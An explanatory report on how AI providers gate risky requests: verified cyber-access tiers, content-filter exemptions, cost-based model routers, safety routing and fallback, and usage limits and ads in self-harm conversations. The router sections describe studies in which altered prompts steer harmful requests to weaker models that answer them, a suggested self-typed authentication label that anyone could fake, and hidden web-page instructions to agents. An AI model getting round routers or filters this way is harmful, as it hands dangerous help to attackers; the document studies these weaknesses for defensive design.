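OpenAI restricts its most capable security model, GPT-6 Cyber, further. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI released it on 5 November 2026 to a small number of approved customers, because of concern that the model could "supercharge cyberattacks" in the wrong hands. TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* explains that an organisation needs access to Daybreak Red, OpenAI's highest security programme, and then separate approval for the model. Each request must also invoke this status explicitly with the access value "daybreak_red". OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*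 describes training the model itself to stay within the scope that researchers set.

Anthropic's programme had a single level until October 2026. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), a September approval letter that a customer posted, unblocked "dual-use" work, which can serve attack or defence. The approval covered one organisation's account and only the uses described in the application, and Anthropic could narrow or revoke it. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the three tiers that replaced the single level.

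| Tier | Who can apply | Main evidence | Work it unblocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations on any paid plan | Photo ID, business registration for organisations, a description of the work | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming vulnerabilities |
| Red Team Access | Organisations with an Enterprise or API account | The above, plus proof such as testers' certificates, an accreditation or a redacted test report | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits |
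| Specialized Access | Organisations with an Enterprise or API account | Authority to test critical systems, and a review in collaboration with the US government | Attack tests on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |

Some limits apply in every tier. Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with stated malicious intent. Approval changes only the cyber safeguards, so a verified penetration tester who asks about dangerous pathogens faces the same biology safeguards as anyone else.

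The universal limits have changed. The September letter named ransomware development, mass data theft and command-and-control infrastructure (the servers from which an attacker directs hacked machines) as work that stayed blocked. The October list, which isn't exhaustive, names none of the three, and Red Team Access now covers "offensive tool development".

According to an earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic may refuse an applicant based on whether it can confirm who the organisation is, whether someone could divert the capabilities, and whom the work ultimately serves. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, whereas in Copilot, law enforcement work is a reason to loosen the filter. The difference makes sense because Copilot's switch lets a detective read disturbing text, while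 Anthropic's programme provides help with breaking into computers.

### Why the sender's identity can change the right decision

In November 2025, a company that writes up doctors' dictated notes was expanding to psychologists and psychiatrists. Müller (2025), in *Azure OpenAI*, reported that Azure's filter reliably blocked phrases such as "no self-injury intentions" and "patient reports past suicidal ideation". Clinicians must record this information. The company had customised its filter, relaxed the other categories as far as Microsoft allowed and requested an exception for self-harm, but the filter still blocked the phrases.

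Some of these blocks look like plain classifier errors. Under Microsoft's own definitions, self-harm terms in a medical context count as safe, so "no self-injury intentions" should pass. A better classifier would fix this without knowing anything about the customer. But wishes or fantasies about suicide count as medium severity, and a therapist may have to record a patient's wish to die in detail. Blocking that record would be wrong even if the classifier rated the text correctly.

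The sender's identity has to come from something the sender can't simply type. A Microsoft moderator suggested that Müller label each note with text that included "AUTHENTICATED_CLINICIAN", and said this might reduce mistakes. If it did, anyone could type the same label and be treated the same way. A login backed by a check of the clinician's licence is much harder to fake, which is the main reason to read account status before deciding whether to block.

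The earlier calculation for filter outages shows how much such a check can matter. Refusing does less damage when *D*/*R*, the damage from one harmful request relative to one wrongful refusal, exceeds the number of legitimate requests per harmful one. Suppose nine in ten requests for attack code come from defenders, and verification admits 90% of the defenders and 1% of the attackers. Verification then raises the number of legitimate requests per harmful one from 9 to 810, so refusing the admitted customers does less damage only if *D*/*R* is above 810.

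Suppose the provider instead admits customers with invoiced billing, which 60% of the defenders and 30% of the attackers have. The ratio of defenders to attackers rises only to 18 to 1. If *D*/*R* is 50, the provider should answer the verified group and refuse the group with invoiced billing. If one answer could do 1,000 times the damage of a refusal, the provider should refuse the verified group too, which is why every tier should keep some limits.

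This argument requires the pipeline to identify the sender before it decides whether to block a request, but not before it classifies the request. A provider could run the same classifier on everyone and check the account only when the classifier flags something. Azure's "Annotate only" setting allows roughly this. The clinician gets the answer, and the application still receives a verdict that its owner can log. Switching the filter off avoids running the classifier but produces no verdicts, so nobody could use them to notice if an approved customer began asking for something else.

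### Weak evidence, stolen accounts and inherited settings

The game developer on Google's forum planned to give trial players the default filter and paying players a looser one. Age verification had seemed too difficult, so the developer intended to rely on payment and a checkbox where players promised they were over 18. Google would have taken the developer's spending as a sign of responsibility, and the developer would have taken the players' spending as a sign of age, though payment proves neither. People who pay also make abusive requests, as Grok's subscribers did in January.

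Even careful verification of an applicant doesn't show who is using the account now. Suppose a provider has 1,000 approved accounts, each sending 100 legitimate requests a day. With *D*/*R* at 50, just 2,000 harmful requests a day would cancel the benefit of the looser filter, and a thief with one stolen account could send that many with a script. The provider could suspend the account and keep the benefit for everyone else, but only if it noticed the misuse, and Google's exemption from human review removes one way of noticing it.

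Anthropic requires more security at higher tiers. Defense Access requires multi-factor authentication, and its API keys, the passwords that programs use, must expire within seven days. From 15 December 2026, this tier will not allow API keys. Red Team Access already requires them to be disabled, along with organisation-controlled devices and background checks. Anthropic normally retains data from everyone in the programme to monitor for misuse. In April, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case* excluded organisations with zero data retention, but some with an exemption can now take part.

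A looser setting can also apply to people the provider never vetted. On Azure, a filter configuration belongs to a deployment, so it applies to every user of an application built on that deployment. This would be reasonable for Müller's company, whose users are logged-in, licensed clinicians. The non-profit's chatbot is a harder case because its purpose is legitimate but it would presumably serve the public. Even after approving the organisation, the provider would know nothing about the person asking, who might be an adult seeking contraceptive advice or someone trying to produce sexual content.

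Anthropic's approval covers an organisation's own code and systems, and each service for customers needs a further application. A security firm can apply to have its staff use Claude for a client who sees only the finished report. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products in which customers can prompt the model themselves. Red Team Access allows an organisation 75 approved users, and if a company on the API exceeds that limit, all its workspaces lose access until it is back under it. On the smaller Team plan, however, Defense Access applies to every user.

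### Testing the programmes

A customer's verified purpose is distinct from its commercial standing. For example, a small organisation might have a documented need for a looser filter but a low bill, while another customer might spend heavily but have no work that requires one.

| Arrangement | Small customer with a documented need | Large customer without one |
|---|---|---|
| Azure's modified filters | Can't apply unless managed or in an eligible programme | Can apply if managed, but still needs approval |
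| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Gets the switch if it has licences and its administrator agrees | Gets it if its administrator agrees |
| Google's BLOCK_NONE, under the old error message | Had to persuade an account team | Could switch to invoiced billing |
| Google's current default | Filter off | Filter off |
| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber | Can apply for verification | Needs verification too |
| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Qualifies on a paid plan if its evidence is good enough | Should not qualify |

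Google's old billing route fails this test most clearly, since a customer could get through it without explaining anything. Azure's process considers purpose, but only for customers who first meet the commercial condition. The Microsoft moderator told Müller that reviewers look for verified clinician logins, audit logs, patient consent and secure storage. A small clinic could supply all of these and still be unable to apply because it doesn't meet the commercial condition.

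Anthropic's Red Team Access comes closest to judging customers by their purpose alone. A small penetration-testing firm can qualify with a year-old business registration, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent redacted report or client reference. Google's invoiced billing also required a business to be a year old, but its other main condition was spending. Anthropic still has a commercial condition, because free users can't join and Team customers can't reach the upper tiers. This partly reflects how the plans work, since Team administrators, unlike Enterprise and API administrators, can't limit access to particular people.

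OpenAI's test is harder to classify, because proof of identity makes a person traceable but doesn't show what the person does for a living. OpenAI asks applicants for the higher tiers to authenticate themselves further as legitimate defenders, which is closer to a test of purpose.

Commercial standing still appeals to providers because a billing system can check it at once, whereas a person has to read a redacted test report and decide whether it is genuine. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications within two weeks, but reviews are taking longer because of high demand. Limiting applications to managed customers shortens the queue but excludes companies like Bell's.

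## Model routers that choose by cost before checking for harm

Many AI services rely largely on the model itself to refuse harmful requests, and some models refuse much more reliably than others. A router that picks a model by price therefore also determines how reliably the service refuses harmful requests, usually without any information about harm.

### How a cost-based router decides

A typical router chooses between a cheap model and an expensive one that generally gives better answers. Much of the research uses RouteLLM, an open-source set of routers that estimate from a request's text how likely the expensive model is to give the better answer. As *RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains, the router uses the expensive model when *P*(*q*) ≥ *α* and the cheap one otherwise, where *P*(*q*) is the estimate for request *q* and *α* is a threshold set by the operator.

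Suppose an answer costs 1 cent from the expensive model and 0.05 cents from the cheap one, and *α* is 0.3. A request to translate a greeting might score 0.05 and go to the cheap model, while a request to find the error in a long proof might score 0.8 and go to the expensive one. If 600 of 1,000 requests score below 0.3, the operator pays $4.30 instead of $10.

*How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin, 2025) describes the same trade-off as maximising *λQ* − *C*, where *Q* is answer quality, *C* is cost and *λ* is the weight the operator gives to quality. The formula has no term for harm. If *P*(*q*) is used as the gain in quality, the expensive model is worth its extra 0.95 cents when *λP*(*q*) is at least 0.95. A threshold of 0.3 then implies a *λ* of about 3.2 cents, which is the most the operator would pay for a guaranteed improvement.

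A one-sentence request for something dangerous could easily score 0.1 because it contains no code or equations, which these routers associate with the expensive model. The training data may also push the score down. RouteLLM's routers learned from about 120,000 synthetic examples and about 80,000 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. If the expensive model refused a harmful request and the cheap one answered it, some voters probably preferred the answer. If both refused, neither did better. Either way, the router would learn that the expensive model offers little benefit on such requests.

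Zhang and colleagues' data fit this explanation for two of the four routers they tested. The researchers scored 250 harmful prompts, comprising 50 direct requests and four disguised versions of each. With a router based on matrix factorisation, the median score was 0.10 for harmful prompts, 0.16 for ordinary open-ended questions and 0.26 for school maths problems. A threshold that split the open-ended questions evenly would therefore send more than half of the harmful prompts to the cheap model. A router based on the language model BERT showed the same pattern. A router that looks up similar past questions scored harmful and open-ended prompts almost identically, and one built on Llama 3 scored the harmful prompts higher.

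Routers can also miss the context that makes a message dangerous. *MultiTurnRoute* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that most routers decide from the current message alone. In its example, a user discusses COVID symptoms and then asks "what should I eat?", which looks simple without the earlier messages. A short follow-up to a harmful request can look just as simple.

### Where routers sent harmful prompts

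The early evidence comes from an April 2025 study by Kassem and colleagues. They tested three RouteLLM routers that chose between an expensive model, GPT-4o, and a cheap one, the small open model Mistral-7B. They also tested two commercial routers from Amazon Bedrock, each of which chooses between models from a single developer. Their harmful prompts were 50 requests from AdvBench, a public collection. The table shows the share of prompts each router sent to its expensive model.

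| Router | Cheap and expensive model | Simple maths | Harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | Mistral-7B, GPT-4o | 100% | 4% |
| BERT | Mistral-7B, GPT-4o | 98% | 8% |
| Llama 3 ("Causal-LLM") | Mistral-7B, GPT-4o | 100% | 48% |
| Random choice | Mistral-7B, GPT-4o | 50% | 50% |
| Bedrock's Meta router | Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B | 70% | 69.3% |
| Bedrock's Anthropic router | Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64% | 10% |

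The open-source routers sent almost every simple arithmetic problem to GPT-4o, although a cheap model could have answered equally well. Two of them sent almost every harmful request to Mistral-7B. Kassem and colleagues conclude that the routers often route requests by category rather than difficulty.

In the test, Mistral-7B gave a harmful answer to every plainly worded prompt and GPT-4o to none, according to a language model that graded the answers. The matrix factorisation router sent 48 of the 50 prompts to Mistral-7B, so a user would have received 48 harmful answers. Choosing a model at random for each prompt would have produced about 25, and always using GPT-4o would have produced none. However, GPT-4o answered 60% of the prompts when the researchers disguised them in one particular way.

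Amazon's two routers gave opposite results. Kassem and colleagues write that commercial routers have the same limitations as open-source ones, but their table shows Bedrock's Meta router sending 69.3% of harmful prompts to the larger model. The Anthropic router sent only 10% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The study measured harmful answers only for GPT-4o and Mistral-7B, so it doesn't show whether the Anthropic router's choices caused harm. If Claude 3 Haiku refused as reliably as Sonnet, the choice between them would hardly have affected safety. The 69.3% is odd because each of the 50 prompts would count for two percentage points in a single run. It matches 104 out of 150, so the researchers may have averaged three runs.

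Zhang and colleagues found a smaller gap between models when they used Mixtral-8x7B as the cheap model. On their 250 prompts, Mixtral gave harmful answers 76% of the time and GPT-4o 10.4%. They set each router's threshold so that about half of the harmful prompts went to each model. A random split would have produced harmful answers to 43.2% of the prompts, and the four routers produced between 40.4% and 45.2%. The routers' scores were therefore almost no help in predicting which prompts Mixtral would answer harmfully.

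All the models in both studies date from 2024 or earlier, and today's cheap models may refuse more reliably. An operator can test this by sending the same harmful prompts to every model behind the router.

### Detecting manipulated routing

An attacker can reach a weaker model by altering a request to change the router's choice, much as a user might by exhausting a budget. Zhang and colleagues tested several published ways of doing this. The most effective one against the matrix factorisation router diverted 92.4% of the harmful prompts that would otherwise have gone to GPT-4o. The share of prompts that received a harmful answer rose from 42.8% to 73.4%, close to the rate for Mixtral alone. The same attack had almost no effect on the router built on Llama 3.

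Attackers were generally more successful at steering requests to the expensive model than to the cheap one. In most tests of the strongest method, they got ordinary requests sent to the expensive model more than 85% of the time. This wastes the operator's money but doesn't weaken the refusals.

As a defence, Zhang and colleagues propose RerouteGuard, a detector that runs before the router. It compares each new request with four ordinary ones and blocks it if most comparisons suggest manipulation. This takes 0.009 seconds, while the routers take between 0.04 and 8 seconds. RerouteGuard caught nearly all known manipulations, but attackers with full knowledge of the detector still succeeded about 30% of the time.

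These results are more relevant to cost than to safety. The researchers tested detection on harmless questions, and the success rates they report are for attacks that steer requests to the expensive model. RerouteGuard also detects manipulation rather than harm, so it is not designed to stop an unaltered harmful request, which the router may send to the cheap model anyway.

False alarms are another difficulty. Zhang and colleagues report an average rate below 2.5% in one passage and below 4% in another. Suppose the rate is 2.5% and one request in 1,000 contains a manipulation. Even if the detector catches every manipulation, about 96% of the requests it blocks will be legitimate.

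### ChatGPT's routing of sensitive conversations

A service can also reverse the order and choose the model based on a safety signal. On 2 September 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of "acute distress", to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. Reasoning models spend longer working through a request before answering, and OpenAI said that in its tests they followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate. OpenAI was adding the safety signal to a router that ChatGPT already used to choose between fast models and reasoning models.

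Users noticed the switches later that month. lex-au's *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* dates the discovery to 27 September and says that ChatGPT was silently sending prompts to an undocumented model, "gpt-5-chat-safety". Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then confirmed that OpenAI was testing a safety router and said it might switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Decoder noted that such topics go well beyond acute distress. heise online's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* found it unclear how sensitive a topic had to be to trigger a switch.

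Many of the complaints came from people who preferred GPT-4o, an older model that OpenAI had brought back after users found GPT-5 less emotional. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching* quotes one user who objected to "silent overrides" and called the model menu "UI theater". According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT*, many experts and users welcomed the safety features, but others accused OpenAI of treating adults like children. ChatGPT's safety signal overrode a choice that subscribers thought they had paid for, whereas Grok's reply to a possibly harmful request had depended on whether the account had a subscription.

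Some unwanted switches are almost unavoidable because acute distress is rare. OpenAI acknowledged in October 2025 that this rarity makes conversations about suicide and self-harm hard to detect. Suppose one message in 1,000 shows acute distress, and a detector catches 90% of these but also flags 1% of the others. About 11 in 12 switches would be mistakes. This error rate may be acceptable if a mistaken switch only changes the tone of one reply, but it is harder to justify if users can't see that a switch happened.

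Turley replied that each switch was temporary and applied to a single message, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. Asking helps only users who already suspect a switch. By October, ChatGPT also showed a "Used GPT-5" note under some replies, according to OpenAI help text quoted in a forum thread, *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)*.

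OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that an update to ChatGPT's default model on 3 October reduced unsatisfactory responses to distress by 65% to 80%. DigitPatrox's *OpenAI confirms GPT-5 is now better at handling mental and emotional distress* quotes OpenAI as saying that this fast model, GPT-5 Instant, now handled distress as well as GPT-5 Thinking. ChatGPT could then send sensitive messages to the fast model, which removed much of the original reason for switching to a slower one.

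By May 2026, OpenAI was emphasising context across conversations. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can use in later conversations. They help with warning signs that build up gradually, which a router judging one message at a time could miss. OpenAI tested the summaries with GPT-5.5 Instant, which was the default model at the time, and didn't mention switching models. It is unclear whether distress routing still operates with the GPT-6 models.

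### Fallback to a less capable model

Anthropic switches requests that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that classifiers check every request to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, including any files, search results and stored memories the model reads. Flagged requests about biology go to Claude Opus 5, and those about offensive hacking techniques go to Opus 4.8. Both models have their own safeguards. *Classifier Fallback & Billing* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) describes the checks as deliberately conservative.

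Opus 5.5 similarly falls back to Opus 5 for biology and to Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. Anthropic blocks attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning rather than sending them to another model.

Anthropic's apps show the user a notice of the switch and the name of the model that answered. If users turn switching off, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead. After a switch, the less capable model stays selected until the user changes it back.

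Tech Jacks Solutions reports that Anthropic introduced this visible fallback on 11 June 2026, two days after releasing Fable 5, and that Anthropic estimates fallback affects fewer than 5% of sessions. Fortune (2026) reports that a backlash began within hours of the release over a paragraph in the model's 319-page system card that described a safeguard. As with ChatGPT, people objected partly because the company had not made a restriction obvious.

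Developers using Anthropic's API must set up fallback themselves. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that only a classifier's refusal triggers this fallback, whereas the gateway fallbacks described earlier respond to errors and outages. If the fallback model is overloaded, the developer receives the original refusal, so this step fails closed.

One of the fallback categories also protects Anthropic's business. The "frontier LLM development" classifier flags requests that could help someone build competing AI models, which Anthropic's commercial terms restrict. Biology and AI development requests can therefore trigger the same switch for different reasons, although the API states which category applied. To discourage large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, Anthropic charges for refusals about biology, AI development and the extraction of reasoning, where false alarms are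 rare. It charges for cybersecurity refusals only if the answer has already begun.

When GPT-5.6 receives a request about cybersecurity or biology, OpenAI may run an additional check that delays the answer. The user may be able to retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster, less capable model that skips this check but keeps other safeguards. OpenAI says this control never switches models without telling the user.

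OpenAI described safeguards for GPT-6 Astra that interrupt a task rather than switch models. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that they may slow, pause or stop the task. Users of ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may be able to review the flagged action, but a task sent through the API stops. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably.

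A model can be weaker because it is less skilled or because it refuses less often, which is why sending dangerous requests to a weaker model is a safeguard at Anthropic but was a fault in the router studies. The expected damage from a request is the chance that the model answers multiplied by the damage the answer would do. Suppose the strong model answers 10% of requests for attack code and each answer does 100 units of damage, while the older model answers 50% but its code does only 5 units. The expected damage is 10 units with the strong model and 2.5 with the older one. For a threatening letter, which both models can write equally well, each answer might do 5 units of damage. The strong model is then safer, at 0.5 units against 2.5. A router that sends all harmful requests to the same model will therefore send some of them to the more dangerous one.

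### Three remedies compared

An operator who wants to keep a cost-based router can put a harm check before it, give every model behind it equal safeguards, or train the router on safety as well as quality. The table applies Zhang and colleagues' rates for GPT-4o and Mixtral to 10,000 harmful requests. It assumes that the cost-based router sends half to each model, that the harm check catches 95%, and that a safety-trained router sends 80% to the expensive model.

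| Arrangement | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Cost-based router alone | 4,320 |
| Harm check, then cost-based router | 216 |
| Cheap model refuses as reliably as the expensive one | 1,040 |
| Safety-trained router | 2,352 |
| Harm check and equally reliable refusals | 52 |

The harm check does best here only because of its assumed accuracy. It beats equal refusals if it catches more than about 76% of harmful requests. The calculation also treats the check's mistakes as independent of the models' mistakes. In practice, a disguised request that gets past the classifier may also get past the models, so the combined figure of 52 is probably too low.

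A harm check before the router is the easiest remedy to add, since the operator doesn't have to change any of the models. The open-source vLLM Semantic Router already does this, using classifiers to check for jailbreaks and personal data before it selects a model. If each classifier run costs 0.02 cents, 1,000 requests in the earlier example cost $4.50 instead of $4.30, so the operator keeps most of the saving. The added delay may matter more, because people often choose cheap models for their speed.

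The check's main weakness is that anything it misses still goes through the cost-based router, as does every request if the check fails open. It can also raise many false alarms. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the off-the-shelf detector Prompt-Guard flagged nearly every ordinary question as an attack.

Equal safeguards make the router's mistakes much less serious, because the user gets similar refusals whichever model answers. They also limit what an attacker can gain by manipulating the router. OpenAI took a step in this direction when it improved GPT-5 Instant. This remedy takes the most work, since someone has to train or configure each model and repeat the tests whenever the operator adds another. A company that rents its models can't retrain most of them, but it can exclude any that fail the tests.

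Different safeguards can be equally protective. Anthropic applies stricter biology checks to Opus 5.5 than to Opus 5 because the newer model is more capable. An operator should compare the damage each model could do with its safeguards in place, rather than the number of requests it refuses.

In theory, a safety-trained router looks attractive because harm can outweigh the extra cost of a better model. For the request that scored 0.1 in the earlier example, the expensive model costs 0.95 cents more, but the expected improvement is worth only about 0.3 cents to the operator. Suppose the request also has a one-in-1,000 chance of being harmful, and the models refuse at the rates Zhang and colleagues measured. The expensive model is then worth using if a harmful answer would do about $10 of damage. Such a router need not cost more to run than the original, but training it requires examples of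 how each model responds to harmful requests.

Harm is difficult to predict in unfamiliar requests. In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) tested this with 393 harmful requests and the recorded answers of 44 models. When they divided the requests at random, the router had seen every category of harm during training, and on average it did better than any single model. When they tested it on whole categories left out of training, the accuracy of its predictions fell from 0.86 to 0.65, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

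The router's apparent performance on these new categories depended on which model it was compared with. Researchers often compare a router with the single model that did best on the test data, but an operator couldn't have known in advance which model that would be. Bhatti and Vaddina also compared the router with the model that did best on the training data. The table shows the share of requests that received harmful answers.

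| Models available | Best model chosen with hindsight | Best model on training data | Safety-trained router |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.7% | 23.0% | 22.3% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 16.2% | 13.9% |
| 44 | 0% | 11.3% | 8.2% |

The router beat the fairer baseline on average, but almost none of the gain came from matching requests to models. In 82% to 91% of the tested combinations, the router sent every new request to the one model the baseline had chosen. If that model is expensive, the savings disappear. The safest of the 44 models refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model.

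These results vary between datasets. Only three of the seven safety-test datasets that Bhatti and Vaddina examined met their preset criterion for a comparison distorted by hindsight. A safety-trained router can be worthwhile where requests stay similar to its training data. A public service can't count on that similarity, because people who want harmful answers will keep trying new kinds of request.

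For agents, some of the danger appears only after the router has chosen a model, such as when the agent opens a web page with hidden instructions. Bhatti and Vaddina estimate that on AgentDojo, a set of tests for such attacks, even a router that chose perfectly in advance would reduce harm by at most two percentage points, partly because the best model already resisted nearly every attack. A harm check that runs only before the router would also miss these instructions, so an agent also needs safeguards in the model and checks on its tool calls.

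## Usage limits, advertisements and product offers in conversations about self-harm

ChatGPT's safety routing can help a distressed user only if their message reaches the router, and a usage limit may block it first. In the earlier cases, the sender often wanted something harmful, so a commercial reply at least meant they didn't get it. A suicidal person needs an answer, but may get a notice about limits or prices instead.

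### Limit notices in reply to suicidal messages

In *Mental Health Tech Expert Says AI Can Help People*, the journalist Hepburn described in early 2025 sending several chatbots the message "I'm in crisis, I'm suicidal, I need help right now". Claude's app replied that the account, which had a paid membership, had reached its message limit for Claude 3.7 Sonnet until 1 p.m. and might still be able to continue on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model. The reply Hepburn quotes contained no helpline number.

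This was a single message, and the notice directed the user to another model rather than a more expensive plan, so it is an example of a limit notice in a crisis but not of a sales offer. As with Grok, the reply doesn't prove the order of the checks. The pipeline may have applied the limit and returned the notice before any harm check ran, or a harm check may have flagged the message but been unable to change the notice. A failure of detection is the least likely explanation, because the wording was so explicit that a simple keyword filter would have caught it.

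Claude now has a banner that offers helplines and a safety-planning tool. Anthropic's *Crisis helpline support in Claude* explains that a detection system separate from Claude triggers it. Such a system could work even when an account has no messages left, if it runs before the limit check. If it examines only the messages that Claude receives, a user in Hepburn's position would still see only the limit. ChatGPT shows a similar message, "Help is available", when OpenAI's systems detect possible distress, and the same condition applies.

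ChatGPT's published design would allow a payment offer in this position, though Hepburn's test doesn't show one. Free users can turn off ads in return for a lower message limit. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, when these users reach the limit, they may see a banner with the options "Upgrade" and "Show ads". The page describes no exception for a crisis. OpenAI says it keeps ads out of conversations about mental health, so a suicidal user could have to accept ads to continue a conversation in which OpenAI would not show any.

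Larger tests can easily miss a limit notice. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) sent 30 suicide-related questions to five chatbots, asking each question 100 times through the consumer app and 100 times through the programming interface. They classed each of the 30,000 replies as direct if it gave specific information or guidance on the question, and as nondirect otherwise. A limit notice would therefore count as nondirect, the same as a refusal or a referral to a crisis line.

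For the most dangerous questions, 4.6% of replies in the apps were direct, compared with 24.8% through the API. Cantor and colleagues suggest that the apps may have extra safeguards. But they also sent 3,000 messages through each app over three days in March 2026, which could exhaust an ordinary usage allowance. Any limit notices that entered the data would have made the apps look more cautious than they were. When a user asks what to do about suicidal thoughts, a direct reply is the helpful one, and a limit notice would count as a failure.

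The totals from a 2025 study also don't show whether any chatbot sent a usage-limit notice. According to Scienceline, the researchers sent suicidal messages to 29 chatbots, 24 of them intended for mental health care, and rated none adequate, 15 marginal and 14 inadequate. A reply that gave too little help was rated marginal if it didn't seem to raise the risk of suicide, so a limit notice might have received that rating.

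An early exit can also direct the user to help. Hepburn's *What Do AI Chatbots Have to Say for Themselves?*, a later test of four chatbots, found that Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, stopped the chat after explicit suicidal language and showed a pop-up reading "Help is available". Users could reach a helpline directory from there, but only after several clicks. The word "suicide" stopped the chat, but "self-harm" and "depression" did not.

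Mental health apps have more places where a payment step could interrupt a conversation, since many charge for some features. In *Money Doesn't Buy You Happiness*, Eagle, Mehrotra and colleagues examined the harms of this "freemium" model in 41 popular apps, using about 41,000 user reviews and their own audits. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care*, a literature review, cites a finding that some commercial chatbots offer instant support from professionals, usually for a fee. An app built this way could correctly detect a crisis and still respond by asking the user to pay for help.

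Withdrawing an app is the most complete commercial interruption. Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* (2026) reports that two of the five apps being tested, Earkick and Youper, disappeared from app stores in April 2026. The two apps had a self-reported total of more than 3 million users, who got no notice and no referral to other care.

### Which conversations ChatGPT keeps free of ads

ChatGPT shows ads below the answer, so an ad doesn't replace a helpline number as a usage-limit notice can. The risk is that someone in distress sees a product chosen to match what they have just disclosed. In *Evaluating the Quality of Psychotherapy Conversational Agents*, researchers played invented patients, and a psychotherapy chatbot called Precision Psychology produced ads based on what they told it. It scored equally low for privacy and harm in every conversation, so the ads were not a one-off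 error.

OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026, for adults on its Free and Go plans. At launch, OpenAI promised that ads would not appear near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". In April it relaxed this rule and, according to the changelog in its *Ad policies*, stopped blocking ads by default from conversations that seek medical, legal or financial advice. Search Engine Journal pointed out in August that the rules on medical advice no longer matched the launch announcement.

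The 20 November 2026 version of OpenAI's ad placement rules still excludes conversations that involve a suicide or self-harm crisis. It also excludes those that involve significant mental distress in a specific person, unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT, or personal vulnerability such as grief, loneliness, unstable housing or serious financial hardship. OpenAI's reasons are that an ad could feel intrusive at such a moment and that advertisers don't want their brands next to unsuitable content. The second reason makes the exclusion more durable, because the advertisers who pay for placement want it too.

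OpenAI decides on placement last, after it has approved the advertiser and the ad. The decision depends on the subject of the conversation, whether that subject is central, and whether the user has disclosed a sensitive personal situation. A passing mention of suicide doesn't necessarily rule out ads, and a student's question about suicide in *Hamlet* might also carry one. Calling a request fiction doesn't automatically permit ads, so a "story" that closely follows the user's own life should not carry one.

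Language models have trouble with the same distinction. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports on an evaluation by Transluce, a non-profit that simulated more than 50,000 conversations between chatbots and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly, but most still helped too readily with suicide-related creative writing and farewell notes, even when the user's distress should have been apparent. Transluce did not test OpenAI's ad safeguards, but these have to recognise the same kind of distress and may miss it in the same conversations if they rely on similar models.

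Another gap concerns the user's next conversation. The placement rules cover the conversation in which the ad appears, and they don't specify whether someone who described a crisis one night can see ads in a chat about recipes the next morning. If personalisation is on, OpenAI may use past chats and memories to choose an ad.

Observations since launch give the exclusion only weak support. *ChatGPT ads explained*, a guide on findskill.ai, reports that WIRED put 500 questions to a free account and saw ads after about 20% of them, but none after questions on some personal or sensitive topics. The strength of this evidence depends on how many questions covered those topics. If every question had a 20% chance of drawing an ad, ten in a row would draw none about 11% of the time even with no exclusion, but fifty in a row would draw none only about once in 70,000 attempts. The absence of ads could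 also mean that advertisers don't bid on those topics.

The largest published audit addressed a different question, which was who sees ChatGPT's ads. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes how Emma Lurie and three other researchers created 91 simulated accounts, held more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 ads. Accounts associated with lower incomes received more ads. Each additional $1,000 of median household income multiplied the odds of an ad by 0.98, so a $50,000 difference would cut them by about 64%. The researchers couldn't explain the pattern and didn't attribute it to deliberate targeting.

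The exclusion for financial hardship matters more if people with less money see more ads, because the system will more often have to distinguish an ordinary budgeting question from a message by someone who can't pay the rent. OpenAI allows approved advertisers to run ads for personal loans, but not for debt settlement.

### Models instructed to promote a sponsor

OpenAI says its ads run on systems separate from the model and don't influence answers. Another company could put the sponsor in the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement by repeating experiments that Wu and colleagues had run on 23 models. They ran each experiment 100 times on each of ten openly available models and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o.

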